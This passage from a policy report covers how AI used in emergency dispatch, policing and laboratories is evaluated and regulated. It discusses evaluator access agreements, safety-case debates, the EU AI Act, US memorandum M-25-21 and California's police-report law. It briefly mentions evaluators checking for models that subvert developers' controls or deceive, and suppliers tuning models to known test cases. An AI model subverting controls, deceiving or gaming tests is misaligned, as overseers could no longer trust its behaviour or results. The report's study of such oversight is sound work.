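| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can use what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
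| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and tests; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |

These are better terms than METR had in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. But deeper access can also mean that readers see less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which reviewed four companies earlier in the year, pointed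 out every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

Critics doubt that such evaluators are independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks ties like these would disqualify an accountant from an audit. Disclosing them helps readers judge a report, but it doesn't stop a company from withdrawing access after a report it dislikes. Researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce agrees that its own access is not at that level. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a voluntary step but also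 considers Altman's promise unmet.

An ambulance service could not learn from any of these agreements whether a model can prioritise calls. Apollo is looking for models that subvert their developers' controls, and Transluce is checking OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. For its own safety argument, the service needs a reviewer with access to its calls, perhaps a university team or clinicians from another region. It can adopt some of the terms of Transluce's agreement, under which Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests for access the company declined. A reviewer who asked the service for 500 recordings and received 50, for example, should be able to say so in the report.

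The review should also come early enough to change the safety argument. In May 2026 METR published a review of the section on models that automate AI research in an Anthropic risk report. It released both its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the update anticipated.

### Doubts about safety cases

Some AI researchers think safety cases encourage bad reasoning. Feakins and colleagues discuss one critic, Greenblatt, who believes safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A manager who has to argue that a system is safe may look for facts that support that conclusion, much as West Midlands Police gave too much weight to evidence that the visiting fans were dangerous.

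Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers know this failure well and call it "paper safety", where the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. They say a proper case grows out of a search for hazards that begins before anyone builds the system. This is a fair description of good practice, but it only partly answers the objection, because an organisation with a deadline may still produce paper safety.

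Another objection, from Bowen and colleagues, is that a developer has to produce only one convincing case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues think this misreads the British military standards that Bowen cites. The armed forces keep reassessing equipment until they retire it.

A possible safeguard against one-sided safety cases is a risk case, a second document that argues the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, partly because the UK Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. Even so, an ambulance service could easily ask one clinician who wasn't involved in the purchase to list every way the model might delay an ambulance. The list would supply defeaters (reasons to doubt the safety argument) that the project team hadn't thought of.

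The most serious criticism comes from Feakins and colleagues themselves, who argue that AI developers tend to write safety cases at the end of development and rely on not having found any problems. An airliner, by contrast, is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the argument for its safety. OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a major training run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behaviour as they become more capable.

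An ambulance service can't repair this weakness, because it buys a finished model and has little or no say in how the developer trained it. It controls the rest of the system, including the rule for patients who aren't breathing, the order in which dispatchers see information and the number of staff on a night shift. It can give reasons for those choices from the start. For the model, it has only the developer's documents and its own test calls, and 300 test calls without a failure can support a claimed failure rate of 1%, but not one in 10,000. If the service needs the lower rate, it will have to use the parts it controls to reduce the risk further.

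## What regulators and public bodies require before use

Laws and government policies require certain tests and documents, and specify who must produce them and by what date. They leave less choice of evidence than an ambulance service has when it writes a safety argument only for itself. The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. In the United States, a memorandum from the White House budget office applies to federal agencies, and California has a law on police reports that officers write with AI.

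The AI Act divides duties between a system's provider, usually the company that develops and sells it, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it.

| Rule | Who produces the evidence | Main evidence | Who checks it first | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, provider's duties | The developer, or a body that takes over its role | Risk management, technical documentation, stated accuracy | Usually the provider itself | 2 December 2027 for emergency calls, policing and infrastructure |
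| AI Act, deployer's duties | The public body using the system | Logs, human oversight, an assessment of effects on people's rights | The public body, which reports the assessment to a national authority | 2 December 2027 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The federal agency | Tests before use, an impact assessment, monitoring | A colleague who did not help develop the system | 3 April 2026 |
| California Senate Bill 524 | The police department | A disclosure, the AI's first draft, a record of who used the tool | The officer who signs the report | 1 January 2026 |

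### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Apart from its bans, the AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists high-risk uses, including classifying emergency calls, setting priorities for dispatching police, firefighters or medical aid, and triaging emergency patients. The annex also covers some law enforcement uses and safety components of critical infrastructure.

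In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk. They are not binding, and the final version was due by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives draft examples of high-risk systems, including an assistant that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker classify the call. Under these examples, the ambulance service's model would be high-risk even though it only suggests a priority and a dispatcher decides. Software that only transcribes calls is not high-risk, even if it picks out keywords. Yet a transcription error could mislead a dispatcher as badly as a wrong suggestion. If a service used transcription software without a triage model, the high-risk rules would not require anyone to test that software.

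For policing, the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* classes tools that assess the reliability of evidence as high-risk. One example is software that checks a video for signs of tampering. It excludes software that matches the marks on a bullet to a database, because the Commission considers this a search for similarities. The examples do not mention DNA mixtures. A model that searches a DNA database resembles the bullet software, but one that advises an analyst on how many people contributed to a sample can change the strength of the evidence. Until the final guidelines address this, a crime laboratory would be wise to treat a model that gives such advice as high-risk.

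The list also has gaps. Police in Birmingham used a chatbot to look up a football club's past matches. Britain is outside the EU, but if an EU police force did the same, the search would probably not count as high-risk, because it assesses neither a particular person nor a piece of evidence.

The European Commission's draft *Critical Infrastructure* classes as high-risk both software that adjusts traffic lights and a live translation tool for transport staff, which could be a general-purpose model. In electricity grids, it classes anomaly-detection software as high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability but not if it flags anomalies for an operator to check, and these examples are hard to reconcile. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, after the draft appeared, may bring more grid tools into the high-risk category because it makes any system a safety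 component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. One of the European Commission's examples is software that interprets flood or wildfire data before commanders decide where to place crews. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, and must record its reasons and register the system. National authorities can ask to see those reasons.

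### Documents, checks and dates

The original text of the EU AI Act, available in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life, check its data, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and tell users how accurate the system is. Accuracy must be "appropriate", but the Act sets no minimum level. A provider might state only an overall accuracy figure, in which case an ambulance service would have to ask for the figure for life-threatening calls.

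Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance. According to the European Union's amendments, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for the biometric ones, such as remote face recognition. No outside body therefore has to approve an emergency-call model before a service uses it.

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Before first use, a public body must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must cover who could be harmed and what the body will do if something goes wrong. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt from this assessment.

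None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the standards that explain how to comply were late. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that the Commission had proposed tying the start to the arrival of standards and guidance, but lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

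Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An ambulance service that installed a triage system in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the rules applied. A system built on a general-purpose model might lose the exemption sooner, because a new version of the model could count as a significant change. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on a related term, "substantial modification", according to CERRE.

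### When an agency adapts a general-purpose model

The ambulance service could subscribe to an ordinary chatbot, write instructions for ranking calls and connect it to live transcripts. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, an organisation that changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk also becomes its provider. The service would then have to produce the technical documentation and compliance assessment that a supplier would otherwise provide. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) likewise reads the Act as meaning that the user, not the developer, defines the purpose of a tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot.

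The chatbot's developer must then supply documentation, explain known limitations and give the service access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. Such an exclusion may also help keep the developer's own product out of the high-risk category. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) reports that whether a general-purpose system clearly excludes high-risk uses is a factor under the draft guidelines. Developers therefore have good reason to write an exclusion into their terms, and an agency that turns the system into a high-risk one anyway would have a provider's duties without the information it needs to meet them.

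Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it to agree in writing on the necessary information and access. This requirement has no such opt-out, so it may give the agency some leverage. The agency would be safer getting the agreement before it buys.

Further training on an agency's own data matters less than a change in the model's purpose. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold at which an organisation becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model, which it reaches when its further training uses one-third as much computation as the original training. If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 100 million tokens (pieces of text) takes roughly 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 55,000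 times less. A police force that did this would not become the provider of a new model, but it could become the provider of a high-risk system without any training, by writing a page of instructions that gives the model a high-risk purpose.

### The US rules for federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, puts the burden of proof on the agency that uses AI. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. The previous administration had separate categories for rights and safety, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

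Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions in certain areas, including safety-critical functions of emergency services, patient diagnosis and the identification of criminal suspects. A system can still count as high-impact if a person checks its output. But an agency can conclude in writing that a system in one of these areas does not meet the definition of high-impact. For example, a federal crime laboratory might argue that the principal basis for a result was an analyst's calculation rather than the model's advice on assumptions.

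Before deployment, the agency must run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes. If it can't inspect the model's code or data, it can query the model directly, or send test data to the supplier and receive the results. Querying the model gives better evidence, because a supplier that has the test cases can tune its model to them. The Office of Management and Budget separately recommends that agencies make sure suppliers don't rely directly on the test data.

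The agency must also complete an impact assessment that compares the system with existing methods, examines the quality of its data and considers its effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. The official must see the reviewer's comments, which makes it harder for the official to claim later that nobody raised a concern. But a reviewer who works for the agency may be reluctant to block a project its leaders want.

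After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal. It must also reassess the system after a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. An agency that rents a model over the internet can do this only if it knows when the supplier changes the model.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary. Limited pilots are also exempt if the officer certifies them, but the memorandum doesn't define how small or short a pilot must be. It also doesn't cover most research, so a federal genomics team could use a model to look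 for disease genes without meeting any of these requirements.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the required practices, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. Outsiders can't easily tell whether agencies met that deadline, because agencies must publish compliance plans, lists of most AI uses and summaries of waivers, but not test results or impact assessments. A compliance plan is evidence of what an agency intends to do, and an absence of waivers doesn't prove that its tests were adequate.

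The memorandum does not bind state or local bodies, which run most American police departments and ambulance services.

### California's rule for police reports

California's Senate Bill 524 requires a police report written wholly or partly with AI to disclose that fact and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that the contents are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the tool and any recordings it drew on.

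These records would let a court or the department trace a disputed sentence or an uncorrected mistake to either the officer or software such as Draft One. But the law doesn't require anyone to measure the software's error rate, before or after officers start using it. A department could meet every requirement with a tool that often misquotes witnesses, as long as officers signed the reports.

### Nuclear safety and aviation

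In September 2024 the British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It offers broad principles for many kinds of AI and bases the level of scrutiny on how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without a person. A language model that searched old maintenance records would need much less evidence than one that adjusted a reactor's cooling. The paper has no separate approval test for general-purpose language models, so an operator would have to justify each use.

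The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, published more detailed guidance in March 2024, but for a narrower set of systems. The guidance covers machine learning that assists or works with people, and sets objectives for the training data, the learning process and the final checks. These objectives suit a system trained for a defined task, such as recognising a runway in camera images, because engineers can specify the conditions in which it must work. They are much harder to meet for a general-purpose model whose buyer can't inspect the training data.

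The European Union's AI Act mostly leaves aviation to aviation regulators. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future aviation rules on AI safety components, so those requirements will reach aircraft makers through aviation law.

### What a laboratory must validate

Clinical and forensic laboratories already have to validate new methods, whether or not these use AI. In the US, federal rules require a clinical laboratory that adopts an approved test to confirm the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and the range of results the test can report. If the laboratory modifies the test or develops its own, it must also establish how well the test detects its target and avoids false signals. The FBI's quality standards for forensic DNA laboratories require them to validate new software that interprets DNA data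 before using the software in casework, and to test it again after changes.

Suppose a laboratory wants to validate a DNA-mixture tool on samples from known people, covering three numbers of contributors, four amounts of DNA and three mixing ratios. That makes 36 kinds of sample. To support a claim that the error rate is no more than 5% for each kind, the laboratory must test about 60 samples of each kind without an error, or about 2,160 in total.

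A general-purpose model could fit this process if its task were narrow enough. A laboratory might fix the model's version, instructions and settings, use it only to check whether draft reports omit a required statement, and test it on several hundred reports with deliberate omissions. An open-ended assistant for interpreting mixtures fits poorly because analysts can phrase the same question in many ways, the model may answer differently each time, and the supplier may withdraw the validated version. A laboratory could avoid losing that version by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

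If the model is part of a diagnostic product, the manufacturer may also be subject to the AI Act. Diagnostic tests fall under EU product law, so AI that serves as a safety component of a test can be high-risk if the test needs outside assessment. In that case, the Act's duties start in August 2028.

### Whether the rules ask too much or too little

The European Union justified its delay by saying that standards and national authorities were not ready on time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is a reasonable argument for waiting until the guidance exists, but it doesn't show that the tests themselves cost too much. The regulation contains no estimate of how many useful tools the rules have held back. The Office of Management and Budget also tells agencies to remove "bureaucratic bottlenecks" while keeping tests for high-impact uses.

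*How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European emergency-number association EENA, describes the Act as a framework for keeping control of AI and thinking about how to use it rather than as an obstacle, though emergency services will have to review some of their practices.

Critics worry more about weak enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to support full enforcement of the Act. There is good reason to worry about self-assessment, since a provider under the Act can judge its own emergency-call system and a US federal agency can choose its own reviewer. Secrecy adds to the problem, because police systems go into a non-public part of the EU's register and M-25-21 exempts US intelligence agencies from its minimum practices for high-impact AI.

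The burden also depends on the size of the organisation. Clinicians might need 500 hours to mark 3,000 stored calls, which a national ambulance service could absorb but a small rural one might not. Small services could share a set of test calls and the work of marking them, much as M-25-21 tells federal agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance. Each service would still need to add some of its own calls to cover local accents and the mix of emergencies it handles.
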